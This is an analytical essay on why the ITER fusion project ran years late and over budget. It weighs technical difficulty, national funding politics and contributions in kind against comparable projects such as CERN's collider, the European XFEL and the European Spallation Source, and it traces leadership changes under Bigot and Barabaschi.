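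The committee warned that the buildings, the vacuum vessel and two of the main sets of magnets could each delay first plasma. These components had different makers in different countries, so bad management at one agency is unlikely to have delayed them all. The difficulty of building the machine could explain the delays, but so could poor central coordination.

The design questions still open in 2013 are better evidence for the machine view. In May of that year, nearly three years after the Council had approved a baseline, the committee recommended adding a set of coils inside the vacuum vessel to control bursts of energy at the edge of the plasma. It had not yet advised whether the first divertor should be made of tungsten or carbon. Both choices concerned the core of the reactor and depended on research still under way at other tokamaks.

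The committee was also worried that the project was putting off some purchases, particularly of diagnostics, to free money and staff for parts it needed sooner. This protected the date of first plasma but risked delaying deuterium-tritium operation.

### The American audit

GAO studied the American share from June 2013 to June 2014. Its auditors compared the Department of Energy's estimates with GAO's guides to good practice. To assess the schedule, they examined two subordinate schedules, for the central solenoid modules and the cooling water system, chosen because these were the most valuable American items. They also asked ten experts in fusion and project management a standard set of questions. They took the reasons for the cost growth mostly from the Department's documents and officials, who had little incentive to blame themselves.

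The estimate had risen about three and a half times, from $1.122 billion in 2005 to $3.915 billion in August 2013. The higher figure was poorly supported because the project office had not tested how it would change if the cooling water system, the most expensive American item, cost more than expected, and nobody had made an independent estimate. The Department's internal reviewers thought $4 billion to $6.5 billion more likely, although four of the ten experts considered that range overstated.

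The expected completion date moved from 2013 to 2033, the year of the last American delivery and cash payment for construction. GAO's text-only version gives 2023, but this must be a mistake, because the same summary describes a slip of 20 years and the full report gives 2033. The confusion is understandable, since 2023 was the Department's estimate for first plasma.

The Department could not turn these estimates into a baseline, which would have committed it to a cost and a date. It had meant to set one in fiscal year 2007, and by 2014 was aiming for late in fiscal year 2015. GAO gave three reasons, of which the Department fully controlled only the last: the international schedule was unreliable, the United States had no stable funding plan, and the Department had not fully accounted for the risks.

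### How a bad schedule and a tight budget fed each other

The unreliable schedule and the unstable funding were connected because, without a credible international date, the Department could not tell Congress what ITER would cost or when the money would be needed. In the summer of 2013 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for energy spending, said she would stop all funding until she had a detailed estimate of the total cost. She later agreed to fund the project for 2014, but about 12% of the money was to be held back until the ITER Council acted on the 2013 management assessment.

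The White House was also cautious, limiting ITER to $225 million a year, partly to protect other fusion research. ITER's share of the American fusion budget had already grown from 22% in fiscal year 2011 to 40% in 2014, when ITER received $199.5 million. For 2015 the administration requested only $150 million because it did not believe the ITER Organization could meet its own schedule. GAO found that $150 million would cover the year's commitments but was too little to meet the official milestones.

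So doubts about the schedule reduced funding, which delayed American parts, and those delays gave everyone more reason to doubt the schedule. The annual limit of $225 million also had a strong effect. After the money spent by mid-2013 and the 2014 budget, about $3.2 billion of the estimate remained, which would take roughly fourteen years to spend at that rate, until about 2029. That annual sum also had to cover American contributions to running the machine, which helps explain why the official date was 2033.

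Spending slowly also raised the cost. Sauthoff estimated that removing the spending limit could cut the total American cost by as much as $500 million, according to Physics Today. The project would pay its staff for fewer years and would not have to leave gaps between designing a part and making it.

It is less clear that the American budget delayed the machine. In 2014 everyone was waiting for the tokamak building, which was Europe's responsibility, and an American part that arrived a year late might still have arrived before the building was ready for it. The Council also let the United States postpone its cash payments and spend the money on urgent components instead. Sauthoff said his office could meet a realistic international schedule if Congress provided the right amounts in the right years.

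Europe's finances had caused a more visible delay. Work on the site stopped in April 2009 while the Europeans negotiated how to pay for their share, and the start of excavation slipped about half a year, from that autumn to the following spring (*ITER construction delayed until spring 2010*, Physics Today, 2009).

### The Senate's attempt to leave

On 24 July 2014 the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft report with instructions for the Department of Energy to withdraw from ITER. According to *Senate Panel Threatens US ITER Participation* (2014), the draft included $75 million, of which $50 million was to complete existing manufacturing contracts and $25 million was to close down the American project. The House of Representatives had already passed $225 million to continue it. The full Senate committee had not yet approved the draft.

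The plan would have been hard to carry out because the treaty barred withdrawal until October 2017, and leaving would not have cancelled what the United States still owed. Dehmer warned that an earlier exit would need the other members' consent and that leaving without it might provoke a response from them. The threat was therefore legally weaker than it looked, but Congress controlled the money and could have stopped paying.

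The United States remained a member but had earned the least credit of any member by the end of 2024, and restricted funding may help explain why. Fusion budgets were still uncertain in 2026. Marshall (2026), in *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity*, reported that the administration had proposed cutting fusion funding by roughly $40 million in fiscal year 2027. That figure covers American fusion as a whole, so it does not show what would happen to ITER's share.

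### Fusion machines built by one country

If the machine is to blame, similar projects run by one government should also run late, and some did. The National Ignition Facility, the American laser that produced the 2022 energy gain, opened years late and well over its original budget. Khatchadourian describes two worse cases. The National Compact Stellarator Experiment at Princeton needed such precise assembly that the laboratory could not build it as promised, and the government cancelled it when it was years behind schedule and tens of millions of dollars over budget. The Mirror Fusion Test Facility in California was complete when it lost its funding in 1986, and it never operated.

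None of these projects had seven domestic agencies or a Council that waited for consensus, so they are good evidence that fusion machines overrun under ordinary national management. But they don't show how large an overrun to expect at ITER. All three were much smaller, and Khatchadourian's article includes two of them because they failed.

Comparing the length of delays can also mislead, because a government can cancel its own machine when the delay becomes embarrassing, and a cancelled machine has no final delay to compare. The physicist Steven Weinberg told Khatchadourian that international collaborations are hard to turn off. ITER may look unusually late partly because a government would have cancelled a national project in the same state.

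Janeschitz, who had helped redesign the machine and was by then a senior adviser at ITER, preferred to compare the project with the Apollo programme. He thought Apollo was a similar challenge but had "unlimited money, and a central team that controlled the money". The comparison supports the budget view and the treaty view about equally.

### How much of the delay this explains

Deuterium-tritium operation has slipped by roughly eighteen years, from about the end of 2020 to 2039. The 2010 baseline, which the Council approved after the design review, had already moved the date to March 2027. Those first six years, about a third of the total, are the part of the delay most likely to have occurred under any organisation, because the original date assumed a design that did not exist.

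Adding all three years that Dehmer attributed to the tokamak building brings the share to about half. That is probably too high, since some of the building's delay came from missing data and arguments about cost, and her three years referred to the schedule for first plasma. A third to a half is therefore a plausible range, though it is a judgement. One could also object that the first six years were never lost, because a realistic schedule in 2006 would have given a later date and the machine would have been ready no sooner.

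Nobody has properly measured how much of the delay came from the machine and national budgets. GAO divided the American cost increase by cause, but it measured dollars rather than months, and it combined international delays and American funding limits into a single figure of $544 million. The science committee found causes that were both technical and managerial. The European Commission listed the complexity of the machine, the immature design and slow management together, without saying how many months each had added.

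Overlapping delays are difficult to divide among their causes, even with perfect records. Suppose the building is three years late because of its design and a magnet is two years late because a government cut its budget, making the project three years late. Fixing only the design would have saved one year, because the magnet would still have been two years late. Fixing only the budget would have saved nothing. The division of blame therefore depends on which delay one removes first. Removing the building's delay first attributes one year to the design and two to the budget cut, while removing the magnet's delay first attributes all three years to the design.

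## The case for contributions in kind, and how other projects use them

Although national budgets delayed ITER, defenders of contributions in kind doubt that governments would have given as much in cash. A member that builds its share at home employs its own people and trains its own industry, which should make its parliament more willing to keep paying. Robert Iotti made this argument to Congress in 2014, though in the same testimony he called the treaty's system of contributions in kind the project's biggest challenge.

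### Money spent at home

Iotti said that about 80% of the American contribution came as parts made in the United States, which directly benefited American jobs and industry. Similarly, Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, said in July 2026 that Russian companies and research teams provide 90% of their country's contribution (Мулько, 2026, *Фальков отметил объединительную роль проекта ИТЭР в отношениях между странами*).

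Governments' actions during the negotiations are better evidence than politicians' statements, since politicians have every reason to praise spending at home. Japan gave up hosting ITER partly in return for orders, and the designers were willing to accept extra costs to share out the fusion technologies. Governments that wanted the work this much would probably have resisted a treaty that sent the same money to a common budget, though this can't be tested.

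The United Kingdom's departure from ITER suggests that a country may give up its membership when the work goes elsewhere. Within Europe, ITER runs much like a cash project, because the EU pays Fusion for Energy, which then buys from firms in many countries. In 2023 the British government chose not to rejoin the Euratom programme, which would have brought it back into ITER. Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023) reported that British firms had missed out on too many of the big construction contracts. Brexit itself caused some of those losses, because the project stopped signing new contracts with British companies, so the case is imperfect evidence that governments weigh how much work their own firms get in return.

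American politics fits the idea less well. Senator Dianne Feinstein threatened to stop ITER's funding in 2013, although General Atomics makes the central solenoid in California, her state. In 2015 Senator Lamar Alexander, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the money, proposed cutting $150 million for ITER, according to *Under new leadership, the long hunt for emission-free fusion energy rumbles on* (Irfan, 2015). His committee had already voted to leave in the previous Congress, on the grounds that this could save close to $6.5 billion. The domestic contracts may be why the United States stayed, but they clearly didn't secure reliable support.

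### Why most members might choose the more expensive system

Governments could sensibly prefer to contribute parts rather than cash, even when parts cost more. In a fictional example, seven members each owe €100 million. If they pay in cash, a central office buys everything by open tender for €700 million. If they pay in kind, each member makes its part at home for €130 million, because it has fewer firms to choose from and every factory needs its own tools. The project then costs €210 million more.

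Suppose each government values a euro spent with its own firms at 40 cents, counting tax receipts, jobs and skills. Building at home then costs the government a net €78 million (€130 million minus €52 million in benefits). Paying cash costs it €100 million minus 40% of the value of the orders its firms win, so cash is the better choice if they win more than €55 million. An average member's firms would win €100 million.

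But the orders may not spread evenly. If firms in two countries won everything, the other five governments would each bear a net cost of the full €100 million. A government that feared this might well prefer a certain cost of €78 million. Contributions in kind act as insurance against losing every tender, and the premium is the extra 30% that the project costs.

The 40-cent figure is the weakest part of the example. Many of the engineers would have found other work, so the benefit of spending at home could be much smaller. If that benefit is below about 23 cents, cash is cheaper even for a country whose firms win no contracts.

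As a compromise, CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, collects cash from its members but has purchasing rules that favour firms from countries that have won few orders. This weakens competition somewhat, but the laboratory still holds the money and signs the contracts.

### All the intellectual property for a share of the cost

Defenders also point out that each member pays a portion of the costs but, according to ITER, benefits from all the scientific results and intellectual property. Iotti considered full and equal access at 9% of the cost one of the main reasons for the United States to stay.

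This is a good argument for joining, but it has little to do with contributing parts. Seven members that paid in cash could write the same clause into their treaty, and each would still get all the results for a fraction of the price. Contributing parts may even make sharing harder, because much of what factory workers learn never reaches a patent or a report. For example, a welder may know from experience how a certain steel plate will bend but never have written it down.

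The right to the results also does not guarantee that researchers can use them. In 2022, fifteen years after the treaty came into force, the United States was entitled to all the results but had not yet made the arrangements to use them fully. That year the US Department of Energy asked American fusion scientists how the country should take part in ITER's research, and 415 of them joined a series of online meetings. *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (Greenfield and Collins, 2022) records that the participants thought almost everything else depended on first improving American access to ITER's information and adapting American software and data to ITER's standards. They called for agreements that would give every American institution, public or private, prompt access to the data.

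### Learning to make a part and learning to run the machine

The claim about industrial learning does depend on members making parts. ITER says that making components prepares each member's scientists and industry for the next step, a prototype power plant. John Parmentola, a senior vice president at General Atomics, told Irfan that the company was learning a great deal from building the solenoid's six magnets and a spare, which he expected to cost about $200 million. Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, gained a plant at Glazov that can make 30 tonnes of superconductor a year, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. In *F4E welcomes European Commissioner for Energy and Housing Dan Jørgensen*, Europe's agency, Fusion for Energy, credits projects such as ITER with the scale of the European fusion supply chain.

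These accounts come from the organisations that received the money, or favour them, but the factories do exist. The skills may not last, because a company that has delivered its last ITER magnet needs another customer to keep using them.

A power plant also requires knowledge that no single factory has. EUROfusion, the consortium of European fusion laboratories, lists separate lessons from manufacturing, assembly and commissioning (testing the finished systems and bringing them into service). A member that supplies magnets learns mostly about manufacturing magnets. Hyundai, for example, knew how to build a vessel sector, but the ITER Organization's engineers found that the edges did not suit the welding machines.

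The American scientists saw this gap in their own country's position. Commissioning had begun at Cadarache with little American involvement, and they warned that this was limiting the capabilities the United States gained and that the consequences would grow. They wanted Americans working at ITER, perhaps with a satellite office nearby because space on the site might be short, though most researchers would still work from home. They had an interest in finding such a gap, since they were also asking for a funded research team, but another order for American magnets would not have filled it.

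Members may also learn integration through their citizens who work at Cadarache, some of whom later go home. Irfan reported hopes that the project would serve as an international academy for fusion engineers. What a country learns this way depends on how many people it sends and what they do there, and a member that paid in cash could send just as many.

American scientists want to stay in ITER mainly for the research, not for manufacturing experience. *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (Baalrud, Ferraro and colleagues, 2020) recommended full partnership because ITER remained the best way to study a burning plasma (one kept hot by its own fusion reactions) at the scale of a power plant. If the machine works, scientists can do this research no matter who built it or where. The claim that members learn by building parts is therefore sound for components but weak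 for the whole machine, which is what a country would most need to know how to build.

### Russia's parts under European sanctions

Contributions in kind also make it hard to remove a member. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU shut Russia out of Horizon Europe and other research programmes, but Russia kept its place in ITER. *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ITER signed an agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute on research, training and the exchange of information. Falkov visited the site the next month with a large delegation. Russia also continues to supply parts. *«Искусственное Солнце» получит новый модуль с российскими деталями* (Dexter, 2026) reported in September that the project would install the sixth module, which has Russian ports, by the end of the year.

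The treaty gives the other members no power to expel Russia. KSE Institute's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* recounts that three members of the European Parliament raised this in May 2025, after the EU's plan to end its dependence on Russian energy left out fusion. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called Russia's full membership deeply problematic because in practice nobody could exclude one party without putting the whole project at risk. The EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed that only Russia could decide to leave.

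In December 2026, Alain Bécoulet, ITER's deputy head for science, told a conference in St Petersburg that nobody else supplies what Russia supplies and that the project would stop if the Russian deliveries did not arrive, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). The deliveries he named were parts of the divertor and of the reactor's inner wall, microwave tubes and diagnostics.

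Bécoulet made his claim while visiting a country whose parts he still needed. It is too strong for the microwave tubes, because Japan, Europe and India make them as well. Given time and money, one of them could probably make Russia's eight. Russia's part of the divertor would be harder to replace, since no other member makes it and Russia also tests the heat-facing parts from Europe and Japan. Splitting a technology between several members is expensive, but it gives the project other possible suppliers if one drops out.

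Olena Lapenko, of the Ukrainian organisation DiXi Group, thinks Europe is using the rules as an excuse. In *The unpeaceful atom*, Lapenko (2026) calls ITER a sanctions exception that benefits the aggressor. She argues that Russia gains knowledge of superconductors, cryogenics and materials for extreme conditions, some of which has military uses, and that several of the Russian institutes involved also do defence work. She also says ITER's legal privileges as an international organisation make sanctions harder to oversee. Because CERN did end its cooperation with Russian state institutions, she concludes that the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

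Lapenko acknowledges that CERN is not legally equivalent to ITER. The two also differ in practice, because Russia was an observer at CERN and CERN's main accelerator was already running. CERN lost researchers and some support in the break, but it was not left with a half-built machine that was missing parts. Its decision shows that a large laboratory can break with Russia, but it does not show that ITER could do so and keep to its schedule. Lapenko's worry about technology still holds, because the clause that gives every member all the intellectual property also applies to Russia.

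The EU's auditors suggested that Russia's involvement would bring delays and higher costs, but the project disputed this, according to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*. So far, repairs to the vessel and the thermal shield, which Russia did not make, have disrupted the schedule far more visibly. The risk remains until the last Russian parts arrive.

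Russia may also have more influence than Jørgensen suggested in 2025, when he described it as "minimised", according to Ground News' *EU says it can't kick Russia out of flagship nuclear fusion project*. Russia would have to approve any new formal British role. In December 2026 the head of the Kurchatov Institute said that Russians would take several posts in ITER's management, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位* (2026), though he may have exaggerated the posts' importance for a home audience.

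If Russia had promised only cash, the other six members could have replaced its share by raising their own contributions by a tenth. Parts are harder to replace, so a government that wants to be able to drop a hostile partner should avoid relying on that partner for them. But the superpowers proposed ITER partly to tie rivals together, and contributions in kind help with that because they make partners hard to drop.

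### Cash for CERN's collider, parts for its detectors

Irfan contrasts ITER, where members contribute in kind, with CERN. The contrast is broadly right for CERN's accelerators but wrong for its large detectors.

CERN's members pay an annual cash contribution based on national income. CERN used this money to build most of the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide. Its own engineers controlled the design, and, unlike ITER's managers, CERN's could change a magnet without asking seven governments who would pay. The United States, Japan and a few other non-members supplied some equipment in kind.

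The Large Hadron Collider was still late and over budget. In the mid-1990s CERN's members approved 2.6 billion Swiss francs for a machine they expected to be ready in 2005. A review in 2001 found that the accelerator would cost about 480 million francs more, an increase of 18%. The first protons went round in September 2008, but nine days later a faulty electrical connection damaged the machine and stopped it for more than a year. CERN had a steady income, so it could borrow to cover the shortfall and repay it over several years, a freedom the ITER Organization did not have to a comparable degree.

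The collider had one problem similar to those at ITER. In March 2007 a support inside an American-built magnet assembly broke during a pressure test in the tunnel, because its designers had not allowed for the lengthwise force. American and CERN engineers designed a repair and fitted it within months. Funding the collider mainly in cash had not prevented a part from failing where it met the rest of the machine, but CERN had its own engineers and money to help repair it.

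The two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, record what happens when the protons collide. Universities and laboratories in dozens of countries built them, mostly through contributions in kind, and each collaboration kept a common fund for shared items such as the big magnets. The memoranda that set out who would supply what were not legally binding. The physicists who led the collaborations could not order a foreign laboratory to change its design and had to get the institutes to agree.

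Each detector had a cost ceiling of 475 million francs at 1995 prices, excluding the wages of the institutes' own staff. Both later needed more money and started without some planned parts, but they were ready when the protons arrived in 2008.

The detector projects count against the view that ITER failed because its Director-General could not give orders, since their leaders had even less formal power. Their suppliers, however, had a strong interest in the result. A physicist who built part of ATLAS wanted to use the data, and colleagues all over the world would know whose part was late. A steel company working for ITER also has a reputation to protect, but its engineers will not do research on the finished reactor. The detector builders also had a large laboratory on site, with its own engineers and workshops.

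### Parts and cash at Hamburg and Lund

The European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, received about half its construction value in kind. Germany covered more than half of the total cost, and DESY, an experienced German laboratory nearby, led the group of institutes that built the accelerator. Construction costs rose 13%, from about €1.08 billion to €1.22 billion at 2005 prices. The first researchers used the laser in 2017, roughly two years later than hoped.

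The European Spallation Source (ESS), at Lund in Sweden, uses methods closer to ITER's. It will fire protons at a metal target to knock out neutrons, which scientists use to study materials. Thirteen countries own it, and more than 100 partner institutions supply parts, according to ESS. Its statutes, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1478* (2015), limit construction costs to €1,843 million at January 2013 prices. A single cost book is the reference for both cash and in-kind contributions. ITER also credits parts at values fixed in advance, so that practice alone is unlikely to explain ITER's record.

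Sweden and Denmark, which host ESS, agreed to pay almost half the bill, according to Science|Business' *Spiralling bill for huge EU research neutron project sees schedule slip*. The construction company Skanska put up all 23 buildings. By ESS's account in 2021, it was handing them over on time despite the pandemic, while the project as a whole had fallen further and further behind. A building is easier to make on time than an accelerator, so Skanska's record is only limited evidence in favour of buying from one contractor.

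Central purchasing can also bring work to a member's own companies. Swedish companies did well in the competition for orders from ESS, and the facility created thousands of jobs in Sweden and the rest of the EU, according to the Swedish Research Council's *Swedish investments in ESS are producing good effects* (2022). The host country's companies have an advantage in such a competition, particularly for concrete, so distant members could not count on the same result.

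The central team at Lund also has more say than ITER's over which work goes to members. ESS (2024) lists jobs for the first years of operation that no member had yet taken. All were already in the central project plan, within funding limits set by the governing council. In 2023 the team removed the items for the target from the list, either because it had found a supplier or no longer wanted to offer them. By contrast, ITER's negotiators had assigned most of the machine before the central organisation existed.

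The Spallation Source still ran late. In 2021 its managers moved the completion date from late 2025 to late 2027, blaming the pandemic and technical challenges, according to Research Professional News' *Pandemic and “technical challenges” blamed for delay to construction of neutron source*. A year later the members planned to contribute another €550 million, according to Research Professional News' *Member countries agree to cover cost hike after Covid-19 pandemic delays construction*. That is 30% of the original limit, though the limit is in 2013 prices and the increase presumably is not.

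Since then the date has changed very little. Lindroos and Jansson (2022), in *The European Spallation Source*, already expected the user programme to be running in 2028, and in April ESS (2026) planned to open at the start of 2028 with seven to ten instruments. But the parts have been slow to arrive. Estonia became the first member to deliver its whole contribution only in November 2025, according to the University of Tartu's *Estonia is the first country to fully deliver its in-kind contribution* (2025).

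| Machine | How members pay | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | Mainly cash | Up 18% by 2001 | Planned for 2005, first protons in 2008 |
| ATLAS and CMS detectors | Mainly parts, with common funds | Above their ceilings of 475 million francs each | Ready in 2008 |
| European XFEL | About half in parts | Up 13% | About two years late |
| European Spallation Source | Cash and parts | Up about 30%, on mixed prices | Late 2025, now early 2028 |
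| ITER | Mainly parts | €5 billion to build, now €18 billion to €22 billion | Main experiment about eighteen years late |

### A machine that cannot start with a part missing

The Large Hadron Collider was late despite being funded in cash, while the detectors and the XFEL, which relied on contributed parts, were delayed far less than ITER. These examples are enough to reject the simplest argument against contributions in kind, but they don't show how much harm such contributions do. There are only a few machines to compare, and ITER is probably the hardest to build and the only one that has to satisfy a nuclear regulator about a fusion reactor. The projects' cost figures also leave out different things, such as the wages of the scientists who built the detectors.

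The other projects could also start operating at lower power or with parts missing, which ITER largely cannot do. When the Spallation Source ran short of money, its director was reluctant to ask the members for more, so the facility planned to begin at two megawatts, which he pointed out would still make it the most powerful of its kind. It can open with seven instruments and add others later, just as ATLAS and CMS could record collisions before every part was in place. ITER can postpone some diagnostics and heating, but it needs all nine vessel sectors to complete the ring, so one late or faulty contribution can hold up all the others.

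Contributions in kind are therefore riskier for ITER than for a detector, and a strong central organization is more valuable. The ITER Organization has a large budget, but most of it goes to staff, contracts and assembly, and until 2015 the Director-General had little discretionary money for design changes. CERN could pay for a change from its own budget. The detector collaborations had common funds, as well as suppliers who wanted the machine to work.

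Bernard Bigot told Irfan that each day spent waiting for a decision on design or procurement cost ITER more than $1 million. At that rate, a dispute over who should pay for a $20 million change costs more than the change after about three weeks. The figure may be high, since he was seeking support for a stronger centre at the time, and many disputes delay only one component. But when a dispute stops work on the whole machine, the centre would save money by paying for the change at once, even if the member was in the wrong.

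## What changed when the leaders were replaced and the treaty was not

In March 2015 the members put Bernard Bigot in charge of the ITER Organization. Four days earlier Pietro Barabaschi had become acting director of Fusion for Energy, which supplies nearly half the machine. The members did not change the treaty, so the years since then come closest to testing whether the treaty or bad management was the main cause of delay. If it was management, the project should have recovered and then kept to its dates, whereas new leaders should have made little lasting difference if it was the treaty.

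The effect of replacing the leaders is hard to isolate, because a pandemic interrupted Bigot's term and the work gradually moved from factories to the site. Some reforms had also begun before he arrived, though they had achieved little. The project met nearly all its milestones in early 2014, but the ITER Organization's *2014 Annual Report* describes performance on critical milestones getting worse in the middle of the year, especially for the vacuum vessel and the buildings.

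### Bigot's diagnosis

Bigot had led France's atomic energy commission for twelve years and had represented the host country in its dealings with ITER, so he had seen the delays first-hand. In *Nature* in June 2015, he wrote that the main problem was "the lack of a clearly defined authority to oversee the entire project". Each member, for example, had a deputy director-general who ran one large department and also officially represented the government at home. A deputy who had to decide on an expensive change to the home country's parts therefore had a conflict of interest.

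He also complained that whenever a problem arose, the parties argued about who should pay. One of the largest buildings on the site, meant to make ring-shaped magnets up to 24 metres across, had stood idle since December 2011 because the contracts for its tools were late.

Bigot thought the disadvantages of dividing up the procurement now outweighed the benefits, but he did not ask the members to stop. The plan he sent the Council in January 2015, before his formal appointment, put the agencies on an equal footing with the departments at Cadarache and gave him authority over all of them.

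### A board, joint teams and a reserve fund

The managers of the central team and the seven agencies now met at least once a month as an executive project board. Legally, very little had changed. A board decision took effect in Japan, for example, because the head of the Japanese agency had agreed to it and could carry it out at home. The board mainly saved time, since disputes no longer had to wait for one of the Council's two regular meetings a year. Osamu Motojima's organisation had created a similar body in October 2014, with authority over critical schedule problems, but Bigot's board could also distribute money.

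Below the board, joint project teams of 20 to 50 people handled technical subjects such as construction and cryogenics. The first team, for buildings and power supplies, was larger and, according to Fusion for Energy, brought together 64 people from the European agency and the ITER Organization in July 2015. Until then, each organization had its own team for the same buildings.

The reserve fund compensated agencies for costs caused by the ITER Organization's design changes. In the earlier example, where a change costs one member €20 million and saves the others €60 million, the board could now pay the €20 million from the fund. Members pay into the fund in proportion to their contributions, so a member with a one-eleventh share would bear about €1.8 million and have little reason to refuse the change. Bigot thought such a fund should equal about 20% of manufacturing costs. For the 2,900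 kIUA of contributions in kind, that would have been roughly €0.9 billion at the 2010 rate. He called it naive not to have created one much earlier.

In June 2015 Bigot blocked every change that affected the design of the buildings, which was the simplest of his steps and perhaps the most effective. Fusion for Energy had started construction with data for only the first floor, and the ITER Organization had not kept to the agreed timetable for supplying the rest. Within about six months of the freeze, Fusion for Energy had finished the design of the lowest three levels and approved the fourth. The agency had an interest in blaming the ITER Organization for the delays, but the freeze is still strong evidence for the management view. Motojima could have done the same, because a Director-General does not need any government's permission to stop his own staff changing the drawings.

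Fusion for Energy also improved, completing an average of 78% of its planned milestones in 2015, up from 63% in 2014. Because it and the ITER Organization changed heads in the same week, these figures do not show how much of the improvement was due to Bigot and how much to Barabaschi.

### The 2016 review and a date without contingency

Bigot called the schedule he inherited "totally unrealistic", according to FuseNet's *ITER council confirms new first plasma date*. In November 2015 he proposed first plasma in 2025. The Council approved only the milestones for the next two years and asked a panel led by Albrecht Wagner, a former head of the German laboratory DESY, to examine the rest of the schedule.

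In April 2016, the panel credited the restructuring with "substantial improvement in project performance" (Dalton, *Iter ‘Heading In Right Direction’, Independent Review Concludes*, 2016). It also confirmed 2025 as the "earliest possible technically achievable date" (Fusion Power Associates, *2025 Earliest Date for ITER Operation, Panel Says*, 2016). The project would meet that date only if nothing went wrong. The schedule contained no contingency, which the European Commission's *Mid-term progress report in accordance with Article 5b of the Council Decision* (2019) called unusual for such a large and complicated project.

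Two articles in Physics Today differ on what the panel thought of the extra €4.6 billion. According to one, the panel confirmed that the project needed the money; according to the other, it found the sum unreasonable. Both could be right if the panel accepted the estimate but doubted that the members could pay. The Council told the managers to stay within what the members could afford, and the managers saved money by postponing parts that weren't needed for first plasma.

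The resulting staged approach divided assembly into four stages. Workers would build a basic machine, test it briefly in 2025, and then add equipment in steps until deuterium-tritium operation in 2035. This spread the cost and let engineers find faults in each stage before starting the next. But it also let managers keep the 2025 date by doing less work before then.

In a 2016 report quoted by Physics World, the US Department of Energy said that first plasma in 2025 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2032, as then proposed, "are not realistically achievable". It suggested 2028 for first plasma, which would raise the US cost from $4.65 billion to $4.76 billion but lower the annual payments. The Department had budgetary reasons to prefer a slower schedule, but it was right about 2025. Its own date of 2028 also turned out to be too early.

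Bigot and the members shared responsibility for the 2025 date. He proposed a schedule with no margin, and they accepted it despite warnings from outside experts, and cut the money he had asked for.

### Meeting the milestones and still falling behind

For a while the plan seemed to work. The European Commission reported that Europe had met every milestone due by the end of 2017. In February 2017 Bigot told American energy officials that progress was on schedule.

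Scientific American compared his timetable with what followed. The first vessel sector was more than two years late, and a large magnet coil that was supposed to be ready to ship that month took until January 2020. The project also postponed the start of assembly from 2018 to 2020. Most of this delay came before the pandemic.

A project can meet its milestones and still be years late because a milestone often marks a step in the work, such as an approved drawing or a finished weld, rather than the delivery of a part. By November 2017, for example, Europe had earned about a third of the credit available for its vacuum vessel work (30 of roughly 90 kIUA), but its first sector did not reach the site until October 2024, according to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). The Council also approved a new set of milestones each year, which made it easier to report success against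 recent expectations than against the original plan.

The Commission's figures suggest that the early improvement under Bigot was more than an accounting effect, but that it did not last. Added together, they show Europe's credit for all its parts rising from about 69 kIUA at the start of 2014 to 344 kIUA in November 2017, or roughly 70 a year. The total reached 657 kIUA by the end of 2024, an average of only about 44 a year over the later seven years. The totals come from different documents and may not be exactly comparable, and much of the early credit was for buildings.

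By June 2022 the ITER Organization privately expected almost three years of delay, but in early July its website still listed December 2025 as the date for first plasma. The Council had asked for a revised schedule in late 2021, so the governments knew too. Bigot died in May 2022, about a month before the Council saw the new schedule at a closed meeting.

The assessors of 2013 criticised Motojima's managers for defending a schedule their own staff did not believe. Bigot had more authority, more money and a free hand with most appointments, yet the public schedule again lagged years behind the internal one. This weakens the view that management was to blame. Both directors had the same incentive to put off asking seven governments for more money.

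### Claessens's allegations

Michel Claessens, ITER's head of communications from 2011, lost his job 23 days after Bigot took over. After retiring, he accused the organisation in *ITER: A Whistleblower Report* (Claessens, 2021) of silencing or dismissing employees who spoke honestly about its problems. Former colleagues told him of dozens of possibly unlawful dismissals and of manipulated data that made the delays look shorter. They also described an unofficial team that reported directly to Bigot and bypassed the managers.

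Claessens had a personal grievance, and many of his sources are anonymous, but some of what he wrote can be checked. By his account, the International Labour Organization's tribunal ruled in 2018 in favour of a head of personnel whom ITER had dismissed in a single day. In the March 2022 version, he said that the managers had planned to put misfitting vessel sectors into the pit to avoid missing a milestone, although repairs there would be very difficult, if not impossible. Two months later they lowered the first module into the pit, and they eventually had to take it out. He also thought the first experiments would most likely begin in 2031, which was far closer to the current plan than the official date of 2025.

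The charge of data manipulation has less support. Internal estimates that later became public show that the organisation withheld its real forecasts, but not that it altered figures.

The ITER Organization eventually accepted one of Claessens's criticisms. He had long objected to its claims about the energy the plant would produce, and in October 2021 it told *Le Canard enchaîné* that the plant's systems would obviously consume more energy than the plasma produced. Its head of communications, Laban Coblentz, told *Scientific American* that the June 2022 document on the schedule was "no longer current or in any sense accurate" after the change of leader, and declined to disclose it. Neither statement addressed the dismissals.

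The allegation about an inner team resembles an earlier one against Motojima, whom people close to ITER had accused of relying on a small group outside the normal structure. Two very different leaders may therefore have responded to the director-general's job in the same way, and if they did, the job itself was at least part of the cause.

### Barabaschi stops and repairs

Barabaschi became Director-General in October 2022. The next month he announced that the defective vessel sectors and thermal shields would need repair, and said the consequences for schedule and cost "will not be insignificant". Assembly stopped during the repairs.

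He deserves some credit for saying so, but it was easier because he was new, the defects had occurred under someone else, and nobody could have hidden the removal of a 1,100-tonne module from the pit. Bigot had been just as frank about the schedule he inherited from Motojima.

Barabaschi's reforms aimed to simplify project management and improve quality control and reporting, according to *ITER Council presents updated project baseline* (2024), published by the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM. His 2025 conference paper, *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development*, adds a "substantial reorganization", changes to major contracts and renewed trust with the French nuclear regulator. His summary does not name the contracts, so the effect of those changes is hard to judge.

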